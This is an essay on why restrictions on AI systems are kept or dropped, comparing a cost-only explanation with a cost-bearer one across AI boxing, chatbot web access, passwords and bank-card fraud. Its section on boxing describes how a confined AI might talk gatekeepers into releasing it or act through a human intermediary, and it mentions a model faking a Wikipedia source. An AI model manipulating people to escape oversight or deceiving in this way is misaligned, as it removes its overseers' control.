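# Who bears the cost of an AI restriction, and whether that predicts its abandonment

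## What is the claim, and what is it meant to explain?

A restriction on an AI system is a limit on what the system may do, who may use it, or when its developer may train or release it. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb is restricted, and so is a model that only vetted researchers may use. Some restrictions disappear within months, while others last for years and draw little complaint.

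There are two competing explanations for why people abandon restrictions on AI. The first is that they abandon a restriction once it makes the system less useful, and all that matters is how much usefulness is lost. The second is that the amount matters less than who loses the usefulness and who gets the protection. An old proposal to keep advanced AI cut off from the outside world is a good place to start, because people have drawn such a sweeping lesson from its fate.

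### Isolation, from 1993 to 2026

Writers on AI risk use "boxing" or "confinement" to mean running an AI system on sealed hardware, talking to it through one narrow channel such as a text screen, and studying its answers before anyone acts on them. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued for a version of this by the early 1990s. He thought that either physical confinement or built-in rules would let people use a superhuman machine safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) rejected both, for different reasons, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

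He argued against physical confinement with a thought experiment. If you were locked in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you do, then over some years of your time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He argued against built-in rules on the grounds that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous machine. He made the same argument about legal bans on automation, which he thought would merely ensure that somebody else developed it first.

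The first objection, that a clever enough machine would persuade people to release it, became famous through a game. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a post to a mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) reported two sessions in which he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. He won at least one such game, by his later account in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page that accompanies a book he wrote with Nate Soares. His published rules barred the person playing the AI from offering the gatekeeper money or anything else of real value, so the game tested persuasion but not profit as a motive for release. Yudkowsky called the results anecdotal.

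Later academic work made a milder version of the claim. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), studied an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even there. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) returned to Vinge's other worry, that the owners of an oracle would be constantly tempted to let it act by itself. A trading firm, for instance, earns more when its software trades faster, and faster trading leaves no time for a human to check each decision. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argued that confinement assumes the builders want to confine the system. Even if one careful group succeeds completely, that helps little if the next group releases its own system for economic benefit or under competitive pressure.

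All of this was still speculation about machines that did not exist. The first real test came with much weaker ones. In December 2021 OpenAI published *WebGPT*, a paper on a language model trained to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The model had live access to the web both during training and in use. The researchers saw risks "both to the user and to others". For example, a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. They judged the actual danger very low, since WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. But they also wrote that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise as models became more capable, even during training.

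On 23 March 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced tools that let ChatGPT look up current information, run code and use services from other companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack. According to the announcement, users had been asking for this since ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI restricted the tools at first. Its own browsing tool could fetch pages but not submit forms, only a small group got access initially, and the code tool had no internet connection. OpenAI acknowledged that being offline made the code tool less functional, but thought it "the right initial tradeoff".

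About a week later, the rival developer Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, a service that let the model act in more than 5,000 applications. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* covered both events under the heading "Competition overrules safety concerns" and pointed out that plugins directly contradicted the box proposal. The newsletter inferred that OpenAI's move had pushed Anthropic into its own. The timing fits that inference, but a week is short enough that Anthropic may already have been working on the connection.

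Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, fits this story less neatly. As late as February 2025, Anthropic's help page *Does Claude have access to the internet?* said that it did not and described Claude as self-contained. Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) announced web search on 20 March 2025, three days short of two years after the plugin announcement. Paying users in the United States got the feature first, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude chatbot gets web search as the great convergence continues* reported, and by 27 May it had reached every plan worldwide. In *Claude can now search the web*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the feature sorely needed, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could already search, and described the gap as one of the big remaining reasons to keep using other models alongside Claude. The help page gave no reason for keeping Claude offline, so it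 does not show how much safety influenced the choice.

By April 2026, companies were no longer holding back web access and later announcing it as a feature. *MolmoWeb* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, presented an open agent for the open web and the data behind it.

### The lesson people drew, and a reply

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* draws the broadest conclusion from this history, that developers will open the box whatever they said beforehand. It argues that anyone can make an AI harmless by burying the computers in concrete and letting nobody near them, but that such a system is ["safe, but useless"]. In its account, developers want their AI to affect the world because customers pay for that, and an AI that reads email and browses the web earns more than one that does neither. It also argues that a company that held back would only let a more reckless competitor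 shape the future.

The page also argues that isolation would not make an AI safe even if a developer maintained it. Suppose the developer lets the AI speak to only one person, Alice. If Alice builds what the AI designs without fully understanding it, the AI can act in the world through her. On this argument, any channel wide enough to be useful is wide enough to be dangerous. Only the first argument, about whether developers would keep the AI isolated, bears on which restrictions survive.

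As a general rule, the claim about keeping an AI isolated would say that pressure to make AI useful defeats every restriction, and that the more usefulness a restriction removes, the more certain it is to be abandoned. The testable core of this rule is the cost-only prediction that the amount of lost usefulness alone decides which restrictions survive. Isolation is awkward support for such a broad rule because full isolation removes nearly everything a system is for, and hardly any other restriction does. A rule that holds for an isolated computer may not hold for a chatbot that declines a few kinds of request. Even when OpenAI launched plugins, it kept its code tool offline for the time being, while admitting that this made the tool less useful.

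Some people who work on AI safety have also disputed the history itself in online discussions. They object that it is odd to fault developers for ignoring calls to isolate their systems, because nobody made any. On their account, the debate over boxing was about a future superintelligence. Safety-minded writers insisted that a box would not hold one, and everyone else agreed. Nobody then demanded a box for the modest systems of 2021 or 2023, though it might well have held them.

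The reply that nobody pressed for isolation is too broad. In 2002, Yudkowsky would play his AI-box game only with people who really advocated a box, so there were some advocates. The physicist Max Tegmark later listed "don't connect it to the internet" as part of the past conventional wisdom about powerful AI, and *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI* reproduces his list, which also warns against teaching it to code. But neither Tegmark nor the mailing-list debaters decide what OpenAI releases. The closest thing to internal pressure came from the WebGPT researchers, who asked for stronger evidence of safety as models improved, which is much less than isolation. Judging by this record, the narrower claim that nobody with power over deployment pressed for isolation looks right.

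### What counts as giving up a limit

Whether anybody abandoned isolation, if nobody in charge ever imposed it, depends on how we define the terms. The same definitions have to apply to passwords, products and statutes. We can illustrate each term with an everyday example, a courier firm whose vans have speed limiters.

| Term | Meaning | The courier firm |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | A limit on what an AI system may do, who may use it, or when a developer may train or release it | A device that holds each van to 60 miles an hour |
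| Usefulness cost | The value lost because the restriction is in force (time, revenue, features or capability), whoever loses it | Two fewer deliveries a day |
| Decision maker | The person or body able to lift the restriction: a user, an employer, a developer or a legislature | The firm's owner, who can remove the device |
| Third party | Someone who neither sets the restriction nor uses or buys the system, but may suffer harm from it | A cyclist on the route |
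| Abandonment | Repeal, weakening, routine bypass or non-enforcement of a restriction, with nothing equally protective in its place | Drivers learn to switch the device off, and the owner lets them |
| Substitution | Replacement of a restriction by a cheaper one that protects at least as well | The owner swaps the device for automatic brakes that prevent as many injuries and cost no deliveries |

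The usefulness cost includes losses to anyone. If the two missing deliveries hurt only the customers who wait longer, the cost is as large as if the owner bore it. A restriction can be abandoned without an announcement. If every driver switches off the limiter, it has been abandoned, even if the company handbook still requires it.

Substitution needs a separate name because otherwise every change of method would look like a loss of safety. The owner with the new brakes has removed a limiter, but the cyclist is no worse off. In practice, it is hard to judge whether a replacement works "at least as well", because whoever drops a limit has a strong incentive to describe the new arrangement as just as safe.

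OpenAI's plugin launch shows the difficulty. The company described third-party plugins as "a safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world", which sounds like a claim that safeguards would substitute for the old restriction. But in the same announcement it warned that plugins could take harmful or unintended actions and could help bad actors defraud or mislead others. Before release, its testers had found ways to send fraudulent email through plugins that lacked safeguards. The Center for AI Safety observed that with a text-only chatbot, a human had to step in before anything happened. The safeguards may have been good, but outsiders are less protected from a chatbot that can act under safeguards than from one that cannot act at all.

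So the launch was not a substitution. Whether it was abandonment depends on what restriction had been in force. No decision maker ever adopted Drexler's sealed machine, so it could not be abandoned. The restriction that did exist was weaker. Chatbots came without an internet connection, in Claude's case by design. Developers later lifted those limits and put nothing equally protective in their place. That fits the definition of abandonment, though it is a smaller event than the phrase "they let the AI out of the box" suggests.

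### The rival explanation

The cost-bearer prediction explains the same events by who bore the cost of the restriction. While a chatbot had no web access, its users went without current information and couldn't use it to get errands done. The developer lost something too, because users who wanted web search could go to a competitor. Willison's daily use of other models is a small example, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic just gave Claude a superpower* described the missing search as a competitive disadvantage that the new feature removed. Since the developer also decided whether to keep the restriction, it could end its own loss at any time.

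The restriction mostly protected people other than users. OpenAI's announcement listed risks to people whom someone might use plugins to defraud, mislead or abuse, and who may never have opened ChatGPT. The reader of a doctored Wikipedia page, in the WebGPT example, is also a third party. Users were at risk too, since a plugin could misuse the information they sent it. But the larger dangers that originally motivated the box, those of a machine beyond human control, would fall on everyone, and almost all of those people have no connection to the company that decides.

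On this account, isolation was weak because the party able to lift it bore much of the cost and received little of the protection, and a decision maker who weighs its own losses against its own gains will drop such a limit. More generally, the cost-bearer prediction is that a limit's survival depends on who bears the cost and who receives the protection. This would also explain the silence noted in the reply. People who do not know that a limit protects them do not write to the company to defend it, while customers who want a feature ask for it from the first day. The silence may have had other causes, including the safety writers' own conviction that boxes were hopeless.

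Isolation cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict that it would be abandoned. Under the cost-only prediction, it should have been abandoned because it was very costly. Under the cost-bearer prediction, it should have been abandoned because much of its cost reached the decision maker while most of its protection went to third parties. The two-year gap between ChatGPT's connection and Claude's also fits both explanations, because as rivals added search, the total cost of staying offline rose and more of it reached Anthropic. Telling the explanations apart requires cases where they predict different outcomes, such as a high-cost limit whose burden falls on people who cannot lift it, or a low-cost limit whose burden falls on the person who can.

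## What does the claim predict for each kind of restriction?

To find cases where the two explanations disagree, we need a version of the cost-bearer prediction that is exact enough to be wrong. Five quantities are enough to state one:

- *C* is the usefulness cost, whoever bears it.
- *a* is the cost share, the fraction of *C* that reaches the decision maker, including through customers who leave.
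- *H* is the expected harm that the limit prevents. A limit that removes a 1% chance of a $100 million loss has an *H* of $1 million.
- *b* is the share of *H* that would otherwise land on the decision maker.
- *L* is the decision maker's liability exposure, what it expects to lose to lawsuits, fines and settlements. Only the part that the limit removes counts here.

### The rule

A restriction is worth having for society as a whole if its cost, *C*, is less than the harm it prevents, *H*. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) calls a precaution that passes this test cost-justified.

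A decision maker that looks after only itself runs a different test. It loses *aC* rather than *C*, because other people bear the rest. It gains *bH* rather than *H*, because most of the harm might have hit someone else. It also gains *L*, which hardly appears in the social test, since damages mostly move money from one party to another. So it keeps the limit while

*aC* < *bH* + *L*

*b* covers harm the decision maker suffers directly or through lost sales, and *L* covers whatever the law makes it pay, so that nothing is counted twice.

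The private and social tests agree if *a* is 1 and *bH* + *L* equals *H*. They differ when costs or harms fall on people who have no part in the decision, which economists call externalities. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats this as one of the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Their example is a system that lets people make sexual images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect. They add that companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace.

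### Two limits with the same cost

Suppose two limits each cost $10 million a year.

Limit A blocks a feature that customers want and fraudsters would use against strangers. Customers get it elsewhere, so the developer bears 90% of the cost. The limit prevents $50 million of expected harm, 2% of which would have fallen on the developer, and saves the developer $0.5 million in expected liability.

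Limit B makes a chatbot refuse a class of mostly harmless questions. Users have no better alternative, so the developer bears only 10% of the cost. The limit prevents $2 million of harm to others and saves the developer $3 million in expected liability. Liability can exceed the harm because it includes legal fees, fines and settlements of weak claims.

| | Limit A | Limit B |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness cost, *C* | $10m | $10m |
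| Cost to the developer, *aC* | 0.9 × $10m = $9m | 0.1 × $10m = $1m |
| Harm to the developer prevented, *bH* | 0.02 × $50m = $1m | 0 × $2m = $0 |
| Liability avoided, *L* | $0.5m | $3m |
| Developer's comparison | $9m against $1.5m | $1m against $3m |
| Developer's choice | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Social comparison, *C* against *H* | $10m against $50m | $10m against $2m |
| Better choice for society | Keep it | Drop it |

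We can't distinguish these limits by cost alone, and the developer makes the wrong choice for society on both. It drops the limit that prevents harm worth five times its cost and keeps the one that prevents harm worth only a fifth of its cost.

*C* includes revenue that the developer loses and its rivals gain. Subtracting that revenue would not justify either decision. Limit A would cost society less, so it would be even more worth keeping. The cost of limit B would fall by at most $1 million and would still far exceed the $2 million of harm prevented.

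The size of the cost still matters in this rule. Dividing both sides by *a* gives the highest cost at which the developer keeps a limit, (*bH* + *L*)/*a*. That is about $1.7 million for limit A and $30 million for limit B, roughly eighteen times as much. The cost-only prediction is that this maximum is the same for every limit.

### Two codes for each restriction

The same restriction can burden the decision maker, benefit other people, and improve the decision maker's legal position. With the speed limiter, the owner of the courier firm loses deliveries but may face fewer lawsuits, and the cyclist is safer. The rule therefore can't be shortened to say that limits fall when they burden the decision maker and last when they benefit other people or the decision maker's legal position, because both conditions can hold at once.

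The slogan also combines two benefits that affect the decision differently. The decision maker takes full account of legal protection, but considers protection for other people only if the law or the market makes harm to them a loss for the decision maker.

So each restriction needs one code for who bears most of the cost and another for where most of the benefit goes. The table gives a prediction and an invented example for each combination.

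| Who mainly pays | Main benefit | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | Decision maker avoids harm to itself | A user makes an AI agent ask before it deletes the user's own files | The user keeps it until the interruptions cost more than the files at risk are worth |
| Decision maker | Decision maker avoids liability | A developer delays a product to remove output that would bring lawsuits | The developer keeps it until the delay costs more than the lawsuits would, and drops it if the legal threat goes away |
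| Decision maker | Third parties avoid harm | A developer withholds a tool that criminals could use on strangers, and no court would hold it liable | The developer drops it, even at a modest cost |
| Other people | Decision maker avoids harm to itself | An employer bars staff from pasting trade secrets into a chatbot | The employer keeps it, even if staff lose a lot of time |
| Other people | Decision maker avoids liability | A developer makes its chatbot refuse medical questions | The developer keeps it, even if the refusals protect hardly anyone |
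| Other people | Third parties avoid harm | A legislature bars shops from using AI to identify passers-by | The limit lasts while nobody pushes, but falls easily once the shops can make legislators feel the cost |

The two explanations' predictions differ most when the decision maker bears the cost of protecting third parties, and when other people bear the cost of protecting the decision maker. When the decision maker both bears the cost and benefits, the predictions are similar because they depend mostly on the size of the cost. When other people bear the cost of protecting third parties, both sides of the inequality are close to zero, so the rule predicts little.

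Customers have no separate row as beneficiaries because their safety matters to a selfish developer only so far as they reward it, for instance by paying more or by leaving after an accident. *b* includes the developer's benefit from these responses.

Some limits also have more than one decision maker, because abandonment includes routine bypass. The owner of the courier firm may want the limiter because it keeps lawsuits away, while the drivers, who lose their bonuses, learn to switch it off. An employer's password policy can fail in the same way, since the staff who lose time to it can write the password on a note. For such limits, the rule has to be applied both to the person who sets the limit and to the person who has to live with it. If the second person has more reason to bypass the limit than to keep it, the limit lasts only where someone can detect and punish the bypass.

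### Customers who can leave

The developer's share of the cost, *a*, depends heavily on what else customers can buy. If every chatbot refuses the same question, the user bears nearly all the cost of a refusal. Once a rival answers it, the user can switch, and part of the cost moves to the developer. The developer keeps Limit B while *a* is below 0.3. If new competitors push *a* above 0.3, the developer drops the limit, even though the harm, the threat of lawsuits and the $10 million usefulness cost have not changed.

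The rule therefore predicts that limits will be abandoned soon after customers gain an alternative. Someone who tracks only the total cost would not anticipate that timing.

Competition also makes delay expensive. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that holds back a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful one. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that investors in 2025 valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. Those valuations make sense only if most of the customers are still to come, so a company that waits risks much more than this year's sales.

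Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by cutting corners whatever the others do, though all would prefer that nobody did. He cites Elon Musk, who said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he decided they were coming with or without him.

Musk's remark is also relevant to *H*, because if a rival will release the same tool next month, one company's restraint prevents only a month of harm. Competition can therefore weaken a limit in two ways, by raising the share of the cost that reaches the developer and by reducing the harm that the developer's restraint prevents. The second effect is easy to exaggerate, and a developer that wants to release something has an incentive to do so.

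### Liability that nobody can collect

Lawsuits protect a limit only if the decision maker has something to lose. Shavell (1986) explains why in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because nobody can collect the rest. In his larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets plans a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely.

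Insurance does not solve this by itself. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne, so he may sensibly decide to go without.

The same ceiling applies to *L*. Suppose a limit removes a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage, and a court would certainly hold the developer liable. The expected harm prevented is $1 billion. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose only $20 billion, so its *L* is $200 million. For a developer with $1 billion, *L* is $10 million. If the limit costs each developer $50 million, the richer one keeps it and the poorer one drops it.

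Trout, who works at an AI insurer, thought many AI startups plausibly could not absorb a $20 billion liability, which is about the most that commercial insurers could feasibly cover. That would put them in the poorer developer's position. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could absorb it, and OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money if their investors did not panic. His figures were from mid-2025 and are now out of date for the companies that have grown fastest.

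Friedman has larger disasters in mind. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. No AI company could pay for a second pandemic. Whether a developer is judgment-proof therefore depends on the harm. The same company may have plenty to lose over a faulty product but very little *additional* reason to guard against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it several times over.

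Trout came to doubt that limited assets are the industry's main problem, reversing his earlier view. He doesn't think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against accidents. This is an intuition, not evidence, but it fits the rule, because a somewhat larger *L* wouldn't change a company's behavior if the race for customers made *aC* large enough.

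Companies can also lower *L* by contract. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes providers of AI legal help, often young and short of money, many of which limit their liability in their terms of service. These terms apply to users who accept them, not to strangers who are harmed, so they mainly reduce liability to customers.

### What courts ask

The legal standard matters as much as the amount of money. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell found that negligence gives companies a stronger incentive to take care, because due care frees them from liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely. In his model, some companies that couldn't pay in full for the harm they might cause still take proper care under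 negligence but would take too little under strict liability.

That incentive reaches only the precautions that courts consider due care. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. If he is right, *L* is large for limits that are already routine in the industry and close to zero for a new or unusually strict limit, however much harm that limit would prevent.

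In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it is doing. Under the Rhode Island law he describes, the victims would have to show that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented this, which may be impossible. Weil is arguing for stricter liability and is forecasting what courts will do. But Bengio and colleagues are also uncertain whether existing liability law suits AI, partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility for what a system does.

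A statute that changes liability therefore changes *L* directly, and may do so without altering the usefulness cost of any limit.

### Buyers who suffer the harm themselves

Trout separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt third parties. The first group includes a consumer who acts on a chatbot's bad advice and a company whose AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down its systems. The second group includes the victims of a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes before anyone has bought it. Market pressure protects the first group more. Weil makes the same distinction and points out that users can leave or demand compensation, while third parties have no business they could take elsewhere. Trout adds that this pressure weakens when customers cannot see how safe a product is.

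*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the customer's side of this mathematically. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs, but sometimes it does something harmful, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. Tsoy assumes that the provider loses nothing directly.

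Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

More safety training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every firm, but it fits each firm's needs less well than training on that firm's own data.

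The provider has a reason to invest in safety even though it never pays for an accident, because a safer model is worth more to the firms and the provider collects part of that value through its fee. Since it collects only part, it may invest less than would be best for the industry. If the provider has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and sells to firms that also do some safety training of their own, it collects half of what its training saves them. If the exponent that discounts its data for the firms' purposes is also one half, its investment under the formulas is a quarter of the level that would maximise industry profit.

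The competing firms err in the opposite direction, generally investing more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. With five firms, and products halfway between unrelated and identical, a firm that lowers its own costs gains about 2.3 times as much as the industry as a whole.

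In our rule, the provider's *b* is well above zero for harm to its buyers, because some of their loss reaches the provider through the fee. Harm to a stranger doesn't reach the provider this way. Tsoy's model includes no payment from the person whose identity an AI agent steals, and it leaves out catastrophic risk.

The model also assumes that safety training does not make the system less useful, so it covers safety spending rather than restrictions. A travel agency that pays for fewer mistakes may still object to a chatbot that refuses to discuss cancellations. The model therefore supports the narrow claim that a developer can profit from protecting its buyers. It has not been checked against how actual firms behave, and Tsoy notes that the mathematical forms he chose may not match real relationships.

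Two of his extensions affect how to apply the rule. When the law moves part of an existing liability from the firms to the provider, nobody's safety investment changes, because the provider charges more. Between a buyer and a seller, the total liability matters, and which of them is liable may make no difference. When the law adds new liability, investment can rise, but the liability also cuts the profits that make investment worthwhile, and either effect can be larger.

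In the second, the firms can switch to another provider, which lowers the fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. This is consistent with the point that customers who can leave weaken limits. Their threat to leave works against a limit when they dislike the limit itself, and in Tsoy's model safety takes nothing away from them.

### Concern for outsiders

So far the decision maker has cared only about itself. Some developers say they care about the public, and some of them may mean it. We can add a weight *w* for the harm that would fall on other people, where 0 means the decision maker ignores it and 1 means it treats their losses as its own:

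*aC* < *bH* + *L* + *w*(1 − *b*)*H*

A developer that gives even a small weight to other people's losses may keep a limit that prevents a lot of harm. For limit A, $49 million of the expected harm would fall on other people. Keeping the limit leaves the developer itself $7.5 million worse off, so it will keep the limit if *w* is a little over 0.15, which means counting a stranger's lost dollar as a little over 15 cents.

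This makes the rule more realistic but also much easier to abuse. If a developer keeps an expensive limit that protects strangers, a defender of the rule can say that *w* must have been high, and if the developer drops the limit, that *w* must have been low. Inferring *w* from the decision can explain either outcome, but it could not have predicted which one would happen.

Estimating *w* before checking whether the limit survived avoids this problem. Promises are weak evidence because they are easy to make. Better evidence is what the developer previously gave up for outsiders when neither customers nor courts were pressing it to. A developer that has kept limit A at its own expense has shown a *w* of at least 0.15. It should then also keep a cheaper limit that prevents the same harm, with the same liability at stake. If it drops the cheaper limit, the rule has failed, unless separate evidence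 shows that the developer's priorities had already changed.

Comparing several limits at the same company in the same period also helps. The company's concern for outsiders should be similar for all of them, so it cannot easily explain why the company dropped one limit and kept another.

The other terms need the same treatment. After a limit survived, it would be just as easy to claim that dropping it would have badly hurt the company's reputation. Trout points out that the simple model of a judgment-proof company leaves out everything its leaders value besides money, but he does not try to measure it. Where nobody has measured *w* in advance, the strictest test sets it to zero. The prediction then fails whenever a developer keeps a limit at a real loss to itself, purely to protect strangers.

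## Did the pattern hold in fields with longer records?

Most AI restrictions are too recent for anyone to know which will last. People have argued about passwords, bank cards, malpractice law and seat belts for decades, so we can see how those arguments turned out. Some of these cases involve precautions rather than limits on use, but the rule from the last section still applies, because a precaution also imposes a burden and protects somebody, and somebody can drop it.

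The table contains five coded cases. Anyone who codes old cases already knows how they ended, so a match between prediction and outcome is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

| Case | Who could drop the precaution | Who mainly paid for it | Whom it mainly protected | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict password rules | The website's operator | Users, and the operator too if they could go elsewhere | The operator, if its password file leaked | Strict rules last where users cannot leave |
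| Security advice to the public | Users | Users | Banks, which refunded most stolen money | Users ignore it |
| Security at cash machines | Banks | Banks | Banks in the United States, customers in Britain | American banks take more care |
| Extra tests and treatment | Doctors | Insurers, taxpayers and patients | Doctors, from lawsuits | It lasts as long as the threat of lawsuits |
| Seat-belt interlock | Congress, and any driver who disconnected it | Drivers | Drivers | It lasts if belts are worth the trouble |

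### Passwords at 75 websites

Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, asked why some websites accept six-digit passwords while others require long mixtures of letters, numbers and symbols. They collected the password rules of 75 sites, including the busiest commercial sites, large American banks, universities and government agencies.

They measured the weakest password that each site would allow. The strength of a rule, in bits, is the minimum length multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of characters to choose from. Six digits give 6 × log₂ 10, or 19.9 bits. Eight characters that must include capitals, small letters and digits give 8 × log₂ 62, or 47.6 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords, so the eight-character rule allows about 218 million times as many. This is a crude guide to security, because "Pa$$w0rd" scores far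 above "hwlbzu", which is probably harder to guess. But it roughly tracks how much trouble a rule causes users.

The median was 19.9 bits for .com sites, 31 for banks and brokerages, 43.7 for .edu sites and 47.6 for .gov sites. Across the sample, sites with more users, more valuable accounts or more frequent attacks did not tend to have stricter rules. Facebook had 400 million users and Fidelity managed $1.4 trillion, yet both required only 19.9 bits. PayPal required 26.6, although it was the favourite target of phishers, who trick people into typing their passwords into fake sites. Ohio State University, with about 52,000 undergraduates, required 41.4.

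Sites with less competition had stricter password rules. The median required strength was 19.9 bits at sites that carried advertising and 41.4 at sites that did not. It was also 19.9 where people could choose another provider before opening an account, and 41.5 where they could not. Florêncio and Herley explain that Amazon has a chance to sell something every time a customer logs in, while a university earns nothing from a login. Both have security staff who want stricter rules, but only Amazon has people who push back against them.

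In our terms, much of the cost of a strict password rule falls on Amazon, while hardly any falls on a government agency. The agency also benefits from the effort its users make. If a site locks an account for a day after three wrong guesses, an attacker gets only about 110,000 tries in a century, out of a million possible six-digit codes. A long password helps mainly when someone steals the site's file of scrambled passwords and can guess without limit. Users are therefore putting up with long passwords mainly to limit the damage if the operator fails to guard that file.

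The cost-only prediction can explain part of this gap. A strict rule at Facebook would waste a little time for each of hundreds of millions of people, which adds up to far more time than the same rule would waste at a university. But traffic does not explain the whole gap. The US Postal Service's site ranked 68th for traffic and required 47.6 bits, while Overstock, an online shop that ranked 107th, required only 16.6.

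The best rival explanation is official guidance. Florêncio and Herley note that agencies and universities may have been under more pressure to follow federal password guidelines, which would produce the same clusters even if nobody considered whom the rules burdened. Seventy-five sites are too few to rule this out, particularly since advertising, user choice and commercial ownership mostly occur together. The data also come from a single period, so they show which sites had strict rules but not which had dropped them.

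The measurements also have a problem. Florêncio and Herley opened accounts at nearly all the busiest commercial sites, but for the ten largest universities they relied on published policies, which may be stricter than what the software enforces. That difference probably does not explain the government results, because they opened accounts at five federal sites and four of those required at least 47.6 bits.

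Banks are an exception because they usually paid for break-ins but did not have the strictest password rules. Federal rules limited a customer's loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days, which left the bank to cover the rest. However, *L* includes only the liability that a limit removes, and a longer password does not stop a customer from typing it into a fake site.

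### Advice that users ignore

A website can enforce a minimum password length, but users decide whether to follow its advice not to reuse passwords or write them down, and to check the address bar for signs of a fake site. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, published the year before the password study, that users are right to ignore much of this advice.

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The calculation then goes as follows:

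1. The average user expects to lose 1% of 10 hours, which is 6 minutes a year.
2. Six minutes is 360 seconds. Spread over 365 days, that is just under one second a day.
3. Advice that prevents the attack completely saves time only if following it takes less than one second a day. Advice that halves the risk must take less than half a second.

The 1% is an illustration. For phishing, Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year, or 0.36 seconds a day. Someone who spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year to save those 2.22, about 164 times as much time as they would save.

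Users mainly stood to lose time, because banks refunded nearly all the stolen money. Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, so even without refunds the average loss would have been 33 cents a year for each adult online. Following the advice therefore took work that mainly benefited banks, and users mostly declined to do it. An earlier study found that the average user had about 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, and used each password at 3.9 sites. Obeying the rule against reuse would have meant remembering almost four times as many passwords.

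This supports the cost-bearer prediction only weakly. Advice whose burden exceeds all the harm it could prevent should fail under either explanation. Herley showed that ignoring the advice is reasonable, but not that people ignore it for that reason. Other researchers blamed a poor understanding of the threats. The average also leaves out harm to other people, such as friends who receive a scam from a hijacked email account. Herley thought much of the advice did some good, but not enough to justify the effort.

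The password length rules and the rule against reusing passwords both burdened users. Users followed the length rules because the software rejected anything shorter, but they broke the rule against reuse, which no single site could easily check. This fits the cost-bearer prediction for cases where one party sets a limit and another has to follow it. Herley's arithmetic applies equally to someone who must approve each step an AI coding agent takes.

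Herley's figures also help to explain why banks, which pay for forgotten passwords as well as fraud, were content with fairly weak passwords. If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help from staff to reset a password, at $10 each, the bank would spend $48 million, far more than its share of the $60 million in national phishing losses.

### Card fraud in Britain and the United States

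The clearest evidence on liability comes from cash machines. In the early 1990s, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, investigated how criminals used them to commit fraud. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) explains that American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was cheating. This rule led to some false claims, but they cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

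British banks denied that their systems could be wrong and told customers who reported unexplained withdrawals that they were lying, mistaken, or the victims of friends or relatives. In one case, a bank clerk issued himself an extra card for a woman's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe her, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed.

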